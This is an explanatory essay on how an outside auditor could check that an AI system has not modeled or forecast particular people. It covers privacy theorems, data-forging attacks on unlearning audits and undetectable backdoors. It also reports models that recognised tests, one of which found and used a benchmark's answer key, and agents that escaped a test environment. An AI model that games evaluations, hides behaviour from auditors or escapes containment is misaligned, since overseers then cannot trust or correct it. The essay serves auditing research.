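# Verifying that an AI system has not modeled or forecast particular people

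## What has to be checked, and why anyone would ask

Verifying that an AI system has not modeled particular people means checking a negative claim, either that the system holds nothing it could use to predict them or that it has never predicted them. The provider, who builds or runs the system, makes the claim. The auditor, an outsider with no reason to trust the provider or the system, has to decide whether to believe it.

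Suppose a country lets a very capable AI system allocate housing, school places and hospital appointments. The provider promises that the system will not forecast named residents' choices, so that those choices stay their own. If the system could predict how a resident would respond to each version of an offer, it could send her the version that produces the answer its operators want. She would still be choosing, but from options that someone had arranged around her known reactions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues) defines human autonomy partly as freedom from "undue external influence", and an offer tailored to one person's weaknesses plausibly counts as such influence.

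The promise does little for the resident unless somebody can check it. She may receive the same letter with the same offer whether or not the system made a forecast first. The provider gains trust by promising, might gain more by forecasting anyway, and faces no penalty for a breach that nobody detects. An honest provider may also be wrong about what its system has modeled, because nobody writes a modern system's knowledge into it by hand.

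Axios (2025) reported that three US senators wrote to Delta Air Lines in July 2025 about plans to set individualized fares with AI, which they feared would push prices up to each customer's "pain point". Delta replied that it neither had nor planned any fare product that targets customers with individual prices based on personal data, and that it shared no personal data with Fetcherr, the start-up behind the technology. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that reply alongside an earlier remark by Fetcherr's chief executive that the company trained its engine on "all the data we can get our hands on". The two statements can both be true. In November, members of the House of Representatives complained in a letter, published by the office of Representative Chuy García (2025), that Delta had answered none of the senators' substantive questions. The exchange does not establish that Delta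 priced by person, but customers had no way to test its assurance that it didn't.

### Person models and group knowledge

Suppose a resident called Ruth Pell, a 52-year-old nurse, has been offered a better post in another town, and 15 of every 100 nurses with her age, income and family situation accept such offers. A system with only this information will put her chance of accepting at 15 percent. That figure is the population baseline, the best prediction obtainable from group facts alone. A system that also has ten years of her letters, which show that she accepted three such posts and withdrew each time in the last week, can make a better prediction.

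A person model is any information, inside a system or available to it, that lets the system predict one particular person better than it could from the groups she belongs to. An individual forecast is a prediction about what one identified person will do, say or undergo, whether the system states it or only uses it to produce some other output. The line between individual and group knowledge is not perfectly sharp, because a group such as "52-year-old nurses in Pell's street" may have only one member. Experimenters can measure how much a system's predictions improve with information about the individual, but someone still has to decide how much improvement counts as a person model.

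Such information could be in several places. Most of these systems are built on a language model, a program that learns from a very large body of text, its training data. Training repeatedly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set how strongly the parts of the network act on one another. Once training ends, the weights hold what the model has learned, but not as readable entries under names like "Ruth Pell". When someone uses the model, it works on a context, which is the text it receives while running, such as instructions, the conversation so far and any documents. Many systems automatically add text to the context from web searches or a company database, which engineers call retrieval-augmented generation. As the model processes the context, it computes internal states, long lists of numbers that pass from layer to layer and disappear afterwards unless somebody saves them. Some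 systems also have a memory, notes from earlier conversations that they can load again later.

### Three claims that come apart

"Our system does not model Ruth Pell" could mean at least three things. The no-capacity claim is that the system is unable to predict her. The no-stored-model claim is that its weights and memory contain no information specific to her. The no-use claim is that, whatever the system could predict, it made no forecast of her, or none that affected its outputs. The promise to the residents is a no-use claim.

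If Pell has left no trace in the training data, the no-stored-model claim is true. But if the system predicts her well once it has her letters in context or can search for them, the no-capacity claim is false. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internals of models, makes the same point about dangerous skills, which a model may pick up through online retrieval even if it never acquired them in training.

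Suppose instead that Pell wrote a newspaper column for years and the training data include it. The weights may contain a lot of information about her, which would make the no-stored-model claim false. The system could still schedule her hospital appointments for decades without using any of that information, in which case the no-use claim would be true.

A system that has only Pell's age and job, and no way to find more, cannot forecast her behavior more accurately than the population baseline. It can still attach a forecast to her name, treat her as likely to leave town and move her down the housing list, which harms her even though the forecast is poor. In this case the no-capacity claim is true but the no-use claim is false.

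Statements by real providers often fail to keep these claims separate. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* concedes that training data may incidentally include personal information, and adds that the company uses the data to develop capabilities, "not to build profiles of individuals". That describes a purpose, and the weights could still hold person models nobody set out to make. The company's *Consumer Privacy* page says it trains its models to decline requests for private information about real people, but a model that declines to give Pell's address may still hold it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) comes closer to a no-stored-model claim. Beam's developers removed duplicate passages to reduce memorization and scrubbed sensitive personal identifiers from all the pretraining data. This describes what they did to the data but doesn't establish how much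 about any one person survived the scrubbing.

### Reasons for wanting the check

One familiar reason to check is that data protection law restricts the profiling of identified people. *Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019) gives a less familiar one. It describes engineers who want a very general AI system to design the mass transit of a new city. They run it in isolation on invented city data, then on stranger invented data, and get sensible-looking designs with arguments and metrics attached. According to the paper, whether they should build depends a good deal on whether the system models humans, because the engineers can see only whether a design looks good to them. If the system's knowledge is about transit, a design that looks good probably is good. If the system has also learned what people approve of, it may have fitted the design to their approval, which makes inspection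 a less reliable test of quality wherever approval and quality differ.

In an invented example, 60 of 100 designs are good, and 54 of those look good to the inspectors. A system with no information about the inspectors makes 8 of the 40 bad designs look good by accident, so 54 of the 62 designs that pass are good, or about 87 percent. A system that has learned what persuades these inspectors might get 36 of the 40 bad designs past them. Then only 54 of the 90 designs that pass are good, or 60 percent, although the designs themselves are no worse.

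Kumar and Garrabrant explain the problem using mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. Modeling humans raises the mutual information between the system's outputs and the human judgement meant to check them, so the audit loses its independence. They compare this to a student who prepares for an exam by studying past papers instead of the subject. They concede that a weaker form of the problem remains without human models, because engineers who keep rejecting and reworking designs are selecting for whatever passes their review.

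Their argument is about models of humans in general, but it applies most strongly to models of the auditors. The auditors' verdict that a system holds no person models is least reliable when the system does hold models of them.

This was a thought experiment in 2019, but *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) collects more recent incidents in which AI models behaved differently under test. On a benchmark for web research, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 inferred from the form of the questions that it was probably being evaluated, found the answer key and used it. Anthropic also found internal signs of test recognition in about 26 percent of problems from a standard programming benchmark, compared with under 1 percent of real conversations. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model may behave well because of the test, or badly because nothing in a simulation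 has consequences.

It is less clear how much recognizing a test changes a model's behavior. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which suppressing a model's reasoning about its situation increased covert behavior. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning models' statements that they are being tested have little effect on what they do. A model can also recognize the format of a test without modeling the person who will read the answers. The incidents show that systems can adjust to a check, but not that they do so by modeling particular people.

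Kumar and Garrabrant raise the natural objection to their own case, which is that a system that serves people must learn about them. It is unclear how to get useful work from a system with no information about what people want. A transit network is for human passengers, and even abstract puzzles reveal something about whoever set them. People who correct how a system reasons, as well as its results, also feed it information about themselves, so a developer who gives up human models may have to give up this safeguard too. Kumar and Garrabrant do not present their case as decisive. They suggest that an AI trained in a computer-generated virtual world would be much less likely to form human models than one trained on human text and video, and today's language models are of the second kind.

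This reply is a stronger objection to a ban on human models than to a ban on person models, because a transit planner can know how commuters behave without knowing what Pell will do on Tuesday. Even the narrower ban goes too far for a tutor or a medical assistant, since much of its value lies in knowing the person it serves. A workable promise would have to say which people and which questions it covers. The point about implicit models still holds. A system may come to predict Pell merely because training rewarded it for predicting what people write, even if no designer intended this and there is no file on her. An auditor therefore cannot settle the matter by asking for a list of the people on file.

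Another motive is the concern that the models themselves might be people. In *Nonperson Predicates* (2008), Yudkowsky worried that an AI seeking the most accurate predictions of human behavior might build simulations so detailed that they are people. It might test and discard millions of them, and each one discarded would be a death. As a safeguard, he proposed a test that returns 1 for everything that is a person and may return either 0 or 1 for everything else, so 0 means "certainly not a person" and 1 means "don't know". Designers could stack several such tests and accept a model as soon as any of them returned 0. They would need only enough of a theory of consciousness to recognize some things that are clearly not people.

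Yudkowsky admitted to having no nontrivial test of this kind. A test that always returns 1 meets the definition but is useless. When a reader asked why the AI could not solve the problem itself, Yudkowsky answered that the AI would have to understand consciousness without ever simulating anything conscious. Yudkowsky's worry is much narrower than the one about Pell's choices, because a record of three withdrawn acceptances can be used to predict her choices but is plainly not a person. But a one-sided test suits both worries. An auditor might hope for a procedure that sometimes certifies "no person model of Pell", never does so wrongly, and otherwise leaves the question open.

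### What an auditor can see

With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs and see outputs. The auditor can still ask the system what Pell and others like her will decide, then compare its answers with what they did. A success rate well above the baseline would refute the no-capacity claim. Failures would show much less, since the system may be refusing or underperforming, or the auditor may have asked the wrong questions. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) point out more generally, in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, that a finite number of queries cannot guarantee anything about a black-box system without additional assumptions.

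White-box access lets an auditor inspect a model's weights and internal states. It also allows fine-tuning, which is further training on new examples and can reveal dormant knowledge. Casper and colleagues describe an auditor who suspects that a chatbot panders to its users' politics. Without white-box access, the auditor can only collect conversations and look for pandering, but with it the auditor can train a classifier to tell from the internal states whether the user has come across as conservative or liberal. If that proves impossible, it is stronger evidence that the answers do not depend on the user's politics. An auditor could likewise test whether a classifier can identify Pell's likely decision from the internal states.

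Neither sort of access reveals what the system did last March. For that the auditor needs records. Casper and colleagues use the term "outside-the-box" for access to training data, source code, documentation and deployment details, and the training data bear most directly on the no-stored-model claim. For the no-use claim the traces of operation matter more: *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) lists logs, the prompts in force, retrieval stores and records of the tools that a system called. If the system fetched Pell's letters before writing to her, a complete log will show it. The provider usually keeps the log, though, so the auditor also needs some reason to think it complete. (The forensics paper classes these traces as "grey-box" access, a term that Casper and colleagues reserve for a partial view of the internals, so the label alone tells a reader little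 about what an auditor saw.)

In practice auditors get far less than this. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that outside evaluators rarely if ever receive training data or model internals. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) adds that the information they do receive is often unverifiable, and that two outside bodies had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. Access may be limited even after a serious incident. After OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three researchers carried out the only external investigation. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that the investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed in advance. They could not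 query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact anything non-public from their report.

How much the missing access matters depends on what the auditor is trying to find out. Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks as auditors, varying their size, the number of queries they could make and how much of the model they could see. More queries and a larger auditor helped more than deeper access when estimating whether a classifier treats two groups differently. Access to the internals was decisive for detecting whether a developer had swapped the model's real answer for its answer to some other input. An auditor who distrusts the provider faces something like this second task, but the experiment used 1,500 small classifiers, which are very different from a system that could run a country's housing list.

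## Mathematical limits on proving that knowledge is absent

Better access would solve some of an auditor's problems, but computer scientists have proved that others would remain. Some of their theorems apply to any useful system, even if its provider is honest. Others describe what a deceptive provider could do undetected, and it is less clear how much these matter when the provider is honest or only careless.

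### Learning about a person from data about others

In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed a standard for official statistics under which nobody could use them to learn something about an individual that they could not have learned otherwise. Users of an AI system that met this standard would never learn anything new about Ruth Pell from it, which would be a strong form of the no-capacity claim.

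Dwork and Naor (2010), in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, proved that no useful database can meet the standard. In their example, the radio host Terry Gross's exact height is secret, and a database gives the average height of women of each nationality. Someone who already knows that Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman can use the database to calculate her height, although that fact alone reveals little. This works even if Gross is not in the database, so deleting her record would not protect her.

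The same thing can happen to Pell. Suppose the housing system's weights hold the fact that nurses stay in a post for six years on average, and the system retrieves an email in which a colleague says Pell always leaves a year sooner than other nurses. The system can now predict that she will leave after five years, so the no-capacity claim is false even though the no-stored-model claim is true.

The general theorem covers any method of releasing information from a database, including methods that add noise or answer questions one at a time, as a trained model does. Its main assumption is that the output is useful, meaning that it gives analysts answers they could not have guessed in advance. The database must also contain some secret, and the output must not give that secret away by itself. Under these conditions there is always a hint, z, that is nearly worthless alone but reveals the secret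 to anyone who combines it with the output. If A is an adversary who has both and A* is one who has only the hint, then

Pr[A(output, z) finds the secret] − Pr[A*(z) finds the secret] ≥ Δ,

where Δ can be close to 1.

The proof uses the output as the key to a code. Because the output is hard to guess, someone who has it can extract a string of bits that looks random to everyone else. If the secret is 1011 and the extracted bits are 0110, the hint is 1101, with a 1 wherever the two strings differ. The hint alone fits all sixteen four-bit secrets equally well, but an adversary who also has the output can extract 0110, flip the hint's bits wherever 0110 has a 1, and get 1011. The leak comes from the output's usefulness, because an output that everyone could have guessed would not work as a key.

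Dwork and Naor call this adversary "arguably contrived" because someone who knows the secret has to prepare the hint. The theorem proves that such hints exist but doesn't show that they are common. People do make remarks like the one about Gross's height, though, and a system that searches the web or a company's email will come across many of them.

Dalenius's standard also rules out inferences that few people would object to. Watson (2026), in *From Statistical Disclosure Control to Fair AI*, gives the example of a survey showing that 99 of 100 people in Alice's zip code smoke, which lets a reader guess that Alice does too. That guess is only the population baseline, and any informative survey will make somebody's baseline more precise. A provider can reasonably claim that its system does no better than the baseline for Pell, but only if it also states what other information the system can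 access.

### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy, which Dwork and McSherry defined in 2006, replaces Dalenius's absolute standard with a relative one. Take a procedure K that involves some randomness, such as a training run with added noise. It gives ε-differential privacy if, for any two data sets D₁ and D₂ that differ in at most one record, and for any set S of possible results,

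Pr[K(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[K(D₂) ∈ S].

The smaller ε is, the less a single record can affect the result. With ε = 0.1, the factor e^ε is about 1.105, so a result that had a 10 percent chance without Pell's record has at most about an 11 percent chance with it. Dwork and Naor imagine an insurer who consults a database before deciding whether to cover Terry Gross. If the database is differentially private, her chance of being covered is almost the same whether or not it includes her record.

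Differential privacy comes close to a no-stored-model claim, because it limits how much the weights can depend on any one record. But a differentially private system can still predict what Pell will do by learning how long nurses stay in their posts and combining that with her colleague's email. If the prediction harms her, differential privacy guarantees only that leaving her own record out would hardly have helped.

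The differential privacy guarantee also weakens quickly for someone with many records. For c records the factor becomes e^(εc), so if the training data hold 40 of Pell's letters as separate records, the factor at ε = 0.1 is e⁴, or about 55, which is too large to be a useful limit. A developer can avoid this by counting everything Pell wrote as one record, but doing the same for everything other people wrote about her is much harder. Differential privacy is a property of the training procedure, so an auditor cannot confirm it by looking at the finished weights.

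Saeidian, Cervia and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Disclosure Prevention with Pointwise Maximal Leakage*, argue that researchers have drawn too pessimistic a lesson from the Gross example. They separate facts about a whole population, such as an average height, from details that are unique to the data in hand, and they show that a system can release the former while protecting the latter. Their measure is the largest factor by which an output y raises the probability of any possible value x of the secret data:

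leakage(y) = log max over x of [P(x given y) / P(x)].

If that factor is at most 2, a detail an adversary had a one-in-a-million chance of guessing remains very hard to guess. The bound depends on assumptions about how the data were generated, but it holds whatever the adversary believed beforehand.

This framework fits the idea of a person model better than differential privacy does, because it compares what someone can infer before and after seeing the output. But it protects simple choices much less well than long, unusual details such as the text of a letter, and Pell's case depends most on protecting a simple choice. Whether she accepts a job is a yes-or-no question with a baseline of 15 percent, so a factor of 2 would still let the estimate rise to 30 percent, and a factor of 7 would allow certainty.

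### Inferring use from outputs

Computer scientists have a precise condition, called non-interference, for part of the no-use claim. It divides the inputs into restricted ones, such as Pell's letters, and ordinary ones, such as her age and the list of vacant flats. A system meets the condition if changing the restricted inputs never changes the output that people can see. In symbols, if two input sequences i₁ and i₂ have the same ordinary part, then q(i₁) = q(i₂), where q(i) is that output.

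Non-interference and non-use overlap but are not the same. A system that forecast Pell's choice from her letters and then discarded the forecast would satisfy non-interference but break a promise never to make one. Reading the letters only to find her new address would violate non-interference, even though the system forecast nothing. But if the letters cannot change the output, no forecast based on them can change it either, which is probably the half of the promise that matters more to the residents.

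Tschantz, Datta and colleagues (2014), in *A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments*, asked whether an outsider could establish either interference or its absence. They had in mind someone studying Google's advertising system who cannot see the code, observe the internal state or reset it. Such an analyst controls some of the inputs and sees some of the outputs, while advertisers and other users keep changing the other inputs. They proved that any black-box method that ever reports interference will sometimes do so wrongly. The same is true of any black-box method that ever reports non-interference, provided the system has at least two possible restricted inputs and two possible outputs. Both results hold even if the system is deterministic and the analyst sees every input and output.

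The proof is short. Suppose an auditor questions a system and concludes that it uses Pell's letters. The auditor would reach the same conclusion about a system that ignores its inputs and plays back the same answers in the same order, and would be wrong. Now suppose the auditor correctly clears a system that doesn't use the letters. A second system could give the same answers to every question the auditor asked, even though it would have answered differently had the letters been different. The auditor would wrongly clear that system too.

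The theorem on non-interference is the main obstacle to proving the no-use claim, because even unlimited time with the live system would prove nothing about untested inputs.

More access helps an auditor prove that the letters affect the output, but it helps less with proving that they don't. If she can restore a copy of the system to an earlier state, including its random numbers, she can run it twice, changing only the letters. Any difference in the output proves that the letters matter, but identical outputs only show that the letters made no difference in that case. When a reset isn't possible, Tschantz and colleagues recommend randomized experiments, which can show that interference is very probable but can't prove it. They left the statistical detection of non-interference to future work.

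### Different data, the same weights

If Pell asks a provider to remove her letters from a trained model, the provider can retrain from scratch without them or use a form of machine unlearning that takes less computation, adjusting the weights so that the model behaves as if it had never been trained on them. Developers of these faster methods have often judged success by how close the adjusted weights come to those of a retrained model. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) showed in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that this test cannot establish deletion, because different data can lead to the same weights.

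Training usually proceeds in small batches. For each record in a batch, the procedure calculates a gradient, which gives the direction and rate at which the model's error would grow as the weights change. It then averages the gradients and moves the weights a little way in the opposite direction:

new w = w − η × (average gradient of the batch),

where η sets the size of the step. Only the average affects the result, so two batches with the same average produce the same weights.

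If a model has a single weight w and its error on a record x is (w − x)²/2, the gradient for that record is w − x. With w = 1 and a learning rate η = 0.1, a batch containing Pell's record, with the value 2, and another with the value 8 has gradients of −1 and −7. These average −4, so the new weight is 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.4. A batch with the values 4 and 6 has gradients of −3 and −5, which also average −4 and give a new weight of 1.4. A provider that trained on 2 and 8 could therefore hand over a log listing 4 and 6. An auditor who repeated the step would get exactly the weight in the log and find no trace of Pell.

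Thudi and colleagues call this forging. One data set forges another if its records can reproduce every step in the training log to within a small tolerance, which auditors have to allow because computers round numbers differently. The theorem assumes that records come independently from one source and that the provider can choose the batch size and draw as many records as it likes. Then, for any tolerance above zero, the provider can enlarge almost any data set so that another one, with no records in common, forges it.

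The average update varies little from one large batch of records to another. If the updates from single records have variance σ², the average update from a batch of b records lies at least ε away from the overall average with a probability of at most σ²/(bε²). With σ² = 1 and ε = 0.1, this bound is 10 percent for a batch of 1,000 and 0.1 percent for a batch of 100,000. Two large batches therefore tend to move the weights to nearly the same place even if they share no records.

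The team also tried forging on a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. For each training step that had used a particular image, they drew many random batches without that image and kept the one whose update came closest to the recorded weights. With batches of 1,000 images, the mismatch was about one millionth. Thudi and colleagues conclude that no property of the weights, or of the log alone, can show that a model has unlearned something. A provider can only claim to have followed a certain procedure, and an auditor has to check that the provider followed it.

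Pell may still have reason to worry even if the same weights could have come from data without her, depending on what replaced her records. A forger might replace her letter with a near-copy that has a different name at the bottom, and the weights would still contain what the letter reveals. Honest retraining without her letters could also leave a model that predicts her well, if her colleagues' letters describe her. Forging defeats a proof that the provider left certain records out, but even a valid proof of that kind would not establish the no-stored-model claim.

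### Behavior that tests cannot find

An auditor could skip the history and examine the finished model for signs that it can forecast Pell, but a malicious developer can defeat some examinations of this sort. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved this in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). A backdoor is a hidden mechanism that lets someone with a secret key change a model's answer by slightly altering the input. In their example, a bank hires an outside firm to train a model that approves or refuses loans, and the firm secretly keeps the power to get any application approved.

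They proved two versions of the result, both of which assume that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any computer to solve in a reasonable time. If the auditor has only black-box access, a developer can add a backdoor to any model, and an auditor without the key cannot feasibly find even one input on which the original and the altered model differ. For some simple types of model, the backdoor stays hidden even from an auditor who has the weights and the training data. In symbols, every efficient test T satisfies

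|Pr[T(backdoored model) = 1] − Pr[T(clean model) = 1]| ≤ δ,

where δ is too small to matter. The proofs work by contradiction, since a test that could tell the two models apart would also solve one of the problems that cryptographers believe to be infeasible.

This matters for both the no-use and the no-capacity claims. A system could pass every practical test for forecasts of Pell and still behave differently for an operator who has the key. However, the theorems concern switching a classifier's answers. They do not show that a developer could hide a large body of knowledge about one person from someone who can inspect the weights. They also do not establish the stronger version for today's language models, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open how far it extends to other common ways of training.

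They suggest that a client could have the developer prove that it ran the training correctly, including how it generated the random numbers. This would work if the developer only supplied computing power for a standard procedure. It is much harder when the developer also designs the procedure, as AI companies do.

### Erasure and copies

All of this concerns the system that the provider chooses to show, and the provider may have others. *Proving Erasure* (Coiteux-Roy and Wolf, 2019) points out that a server cannot prove it kept no secret backup, because copying a digital file does not change the file. The argument assumes only that the provider may have a storage device the auditor doesn't know about. A provider that erases Pell's letters and one that first copies them to a disk in another building can send the auditor identical messages, so no test of those messages can tell the two providers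 apart. A provider could likewise retrain its model without the letters, submit the new weights for inspection and keep using the old ones.

Bartusek and Khurana (2022) note in *Cryptography with Certified Deletion* that no cryptographic method can enforce European and Californian deletion rights against a malicious company that holds ordinary, non-quantum data. An outsider therefore cannot prove that such a company has no stored model of a person, whatever happens to the model it displays.

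Quantum physics makes it possible to prove deletion when the data is stored in quantum particles. A particle can carry a bit in either of two encodings. Measuring it in the right encoding gives the bit, while measuring it in the wrong one gives a random result and destroys the original. In Coiteux-Roy and Wolf's protocol, the user stores a message on a server in one encoding and scatters random check bits through it in the other, at positions only she knows. To delete the message, the server measures everything in the check bits' encoding and reports the results, which gives the correct check bits and destroys the message. If the server had first read everything in the message's encoding, it would have scrambled the check bits and would get each one right only half the time. With 20 check bits, its chance of passing would be about one in a million.

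The protocol usually fails to detect a server that reads only a few positions. With 900 message bits and 100 check bits, a server that reads one position still passes 95 percent of the time. Bartusek and Khurana avoid this weakness by spreading each message bit over many positions and encrypting the record of which encoding each position uses. They proved that once the server has produced a valid certificate, whatever it still holds reveals almost nothing about the message, even to someone with unlimited computing power who later breaks the encryption.

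None of this helps with existing models. Their weights are stored as ordinary data, and Pell's letters were ordinary files when the provider got them, so anyone could have copied either. Certified deletion covers only data that somebody put into quantum form before handing it over, and the newest schemes have the same restriction. In *Proofs of No Intrusion*, Goyal and Raizes (2025) show how a user with an ordinary computer could repeatedly check that nobody has stolen her data without destroying it, but the server must be a quantum computer. Bartusek and Khurana also describe how a server could process encrypted quantum data without reading it and delete it afterwards, but their guarantee assumes that the server behaves honestly during the processing.

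### Honest and careless providers

Dwork and Naor's theorem applies even to a provider that is not trying to deceive anyone. If the provider's system is useful, someone with the right hint can still use it to work out things about Pell, so the provider shouldn't promise that this is impossible.

Forging, in contrast, takes deliberate effort, and it is harder than the example with one weight suggests. In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) trained four small networks and repeated the training steps to measure how much an honest rerun differs from the log. At standard numerical precision and on the same hardware, the gap never exceeded about one millionth. They then ran the published forging attacks. When the forger had to replace a whole batch, the gap was at least 10,000 times the largest honest one, or 100 times with the coarsest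 number format. An auditor who knew the normal size of the error would have caught these forgeries easily.

Replacing one record in a batch of 100 was easier, and in the coarsest format the gap was sometimes no larger than the rounding error in honest training. This is closer to Pell's case, because she is one person among many. But training usually goes through the data repeatedly, so a forger would have to succeed at every step that used her record. The attacks worked well at some stages of training and badly at others.

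The forger could also invent records instead of borrowing real ones. Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, studied how many possible records x̃ would do as a substitute for a given record x*, meaning that

‖gradient(x̃) − gradient(x*)‖ ≤ ε.

They proved that, under fairly mild conditions, the volume of suitable records shrinks at least as fast as ε^((d−r)/2), where d is the number of values in a record and r is a smaller number that depends on the model. If d − r = 20 and ε = 0.01, this factor is 10⁻²⁰. A forger does not pick records at random, so rarity alone won't prevent forgery. Dixit and colleagues argue that invented records would have to look very unlike normal data, which an auditor could notice by running statistical checks on the logged batches. At present, borrowed records tend to give the wrong weights and invented ones are likely to look abnormal, though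 forgers may find better methods.

These checks can also reject an honest provider's log. Suliman and colleagues describe an auditor whose own reruns differ by about 10⁻⁸ and who sets the tolerance at that level. If the provider trained on a different graphics chip, its truthful log could be off by 10⁻⁶, a hundred times the limit. A careless provider may never have kept the complete log of batches and weights that these checks, like other proofs of training, require. Its likely mistake is to remove Pell's column from one folder and overlook a copy in another, a simpler error than forgery. No theorem rules out an auditor finding that copy, and practical deletion checks look for this kind of error.

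Developers don't hide behavior behind a cryptographic problem by accident, either. If a careless provider's model forecasts Pell, the theorem of Goldwasser and colleagues gives no reason to think that inspection must miss it, although it may miss it for other reasons. An honest provider could still be the victim, like the bank with its loan model, because many companies build on models that others trained and cannot vouch for what those developers did.

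For black-box tests, malice and carelessness differ in whether the system treats the auditor's cases like any others. If it does, ordinary statistics apply. Suppose an auditor picks 3,000 real decisions at random, reruns each with the person's letters altered, and finds that none changes. If such alterations changed more than one decision in a thousand, she would have had at least a 95 percent chance of seeing a change. This is useful evidence about the system as a whole, but weak evidence about Pell, who might be one of the rare exceptions. The calculation also assumes that the system cannot recognize a test, and the incidents with Claude Opus 4.6 and other models suggest that even an honest provider's system might recognize one.

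Carelessness is hardest to tell from deceit when a provider claims to have erased data, because a forgotten backup and a hidden one look the same from outside. A careless provider, however, will let the auditor search. She can check the backup schedules, the old versions of the model and the contractors who received the data, and one surviving copy refutes the claim. If she finds none, each place she has searched makes the claim more believable, but she still relies on the provider for the list of places.

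## Experiments on how AI comes to predict particular people

An auditor searching a system for person models needs to know roughly how much such models usually improve its predictions and what material the system needs to form them. Most experiments on this come from researchers with other aims, such as replacing survey respondents or finding out how predictable people's lives are.

### Measuring information about an individual

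Suppose the members of a group answer yes to a certain kind of question 60 percent of the time, but half of them say yes with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.3. Someone who knows only the group should expect a yes with probability 0.6. Information theory measures the remaining uncertainty in bits, using the formula

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p),

which gives 1 bit for a fair coin toss and 0 for a certainty. For p = 0.6 the uncertainty is 0.971 bits. Someone who also knows which half a person belongs to faces 0.469 bits for the people who usually say yes and 0.881 for the others, or 0.675 on average. The difference, about 0.30 bits per question, is the individual-specific information, meaning the gain in prediction over the population baseline.

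An auditor can estimate this gain by comparing a system's forecasts with what people did. Each answer scores

log₂ (system's probability for that answer / baseline probability for it).

If the system gives a person a 90 percent chance of saying yes, it scores about 0.58 bits if she says yes and −2 bits if she says no. The average score over many questions and people is 0.30 bits when the system's probabilities are right, and lower when they are wrong. A measured gain is therefore a lower estimate of the information the system could have.

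The auditor can use the same score to work out how many answers she needs. At 0.30 bits each, 20 answers add up to about 6 bits, so they were 2⁶ = 64 times as probable under the system's forecasts as under the baseline. At a tenth of that gain per answer, she would need 200 answers, and few people have 200 comparable decisions on record.

Counting correct guesses is simpler but can miss a person model entirely. In Ruth Pell's group, 15 percent of nurses accept when offered a post in another town. If their letters reveal that a quarter of the nurses accept 45 percent of such offers and the rest only 5 percent, the best guess for every nurse is still that she will decline, so the share of correct guesses stays at 85 percent. But the letters provide about 0.15 bits of information per offer, and an operator who has read them can pick out nurses who are nine times as likely to accept as the others.

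### Digital twins

Researchers often use "digital twin" to mean a language model that answers questions as one real person would. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, built twins of 1,052 American adults. Each participant spent about two hours telling an AI voice interviewer about their life and opinions. Participants then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running questionnaire on American attitudes, took a personality test and played economic games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated all three. To simulate a participant, the team put the interview transcript into a language model's context and told the model to answer as that person, leaving out survey questions that overlapped with the interview.

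In the current version of the study, which uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, a model with only demographic facts chose the participant's actual survey answer 60.4 percent of the time. Predicting the most common answer for everyone would have been right 59.3 percent of the time. The interview raised the model's accuracy to 69.4 percent, and the interview combined with other survey answers raised it to 72.8 percent. Participants themselves repeated their earlier answers only 79.5 percent of the time, so the added personal information closed about two thirds of the gap between the demographic prediction and the participants' own consistency. It did not improve predictions in the economic games, where the average error was 0.27 with demographics and 0.29 with the full record.

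Accounts of this project usually quote higher numbers. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) reports 86 percent for twins with both interview and survey data and 74 percent for twins with demographics alone. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) reports 85 percent for the interview twins and about 70 percent for demographics. These figures come from earlier versions and are normalized by dividing the twin's accuracy by how consistently participants repeat their own answers. For example, if a twin is right 69 percent of the time and the person gives the same answers 80 percent of the time when asked again, the twin scores 86 percent.

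Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, came to a much less flattering result. They took people who had already answered more than 500 questions about their personality, abilities and preferences, and invited them to 19 new studies on subjects such as hiring algorithms and sharing misinformation. Across 164 outcomes they scored each prediction by its closeness to the person's answer:

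closeness = 1 − |prediction − answer| / range of the scale.

On a scale from 1 to 7, predicting 6 for someone who answered 5 scores 0.833. Twins with the full record averaged 0.748 and twins with only demographics averaged 0.746, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Random answers scored 0.629.

| Information used | Park and colleagues: exact matches | The same, normalized | Peng and colleagues: closeness | Peng and colleagues: correlation across people |
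| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random answers | 35% | 44% | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing about the person | 59.3% | 75% | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 76% | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Full record | 72.8% | 92% | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | – | – |

Digital twins can be both "86 percent accurate" and "barely better than demographics". Normalizing raises every score, including that of a method that gives everybody the same answer, which gets 75 percent. Scoring by closeness gives credit for near misses, so even random answers score fairly well and personal information can't raise the score much further.

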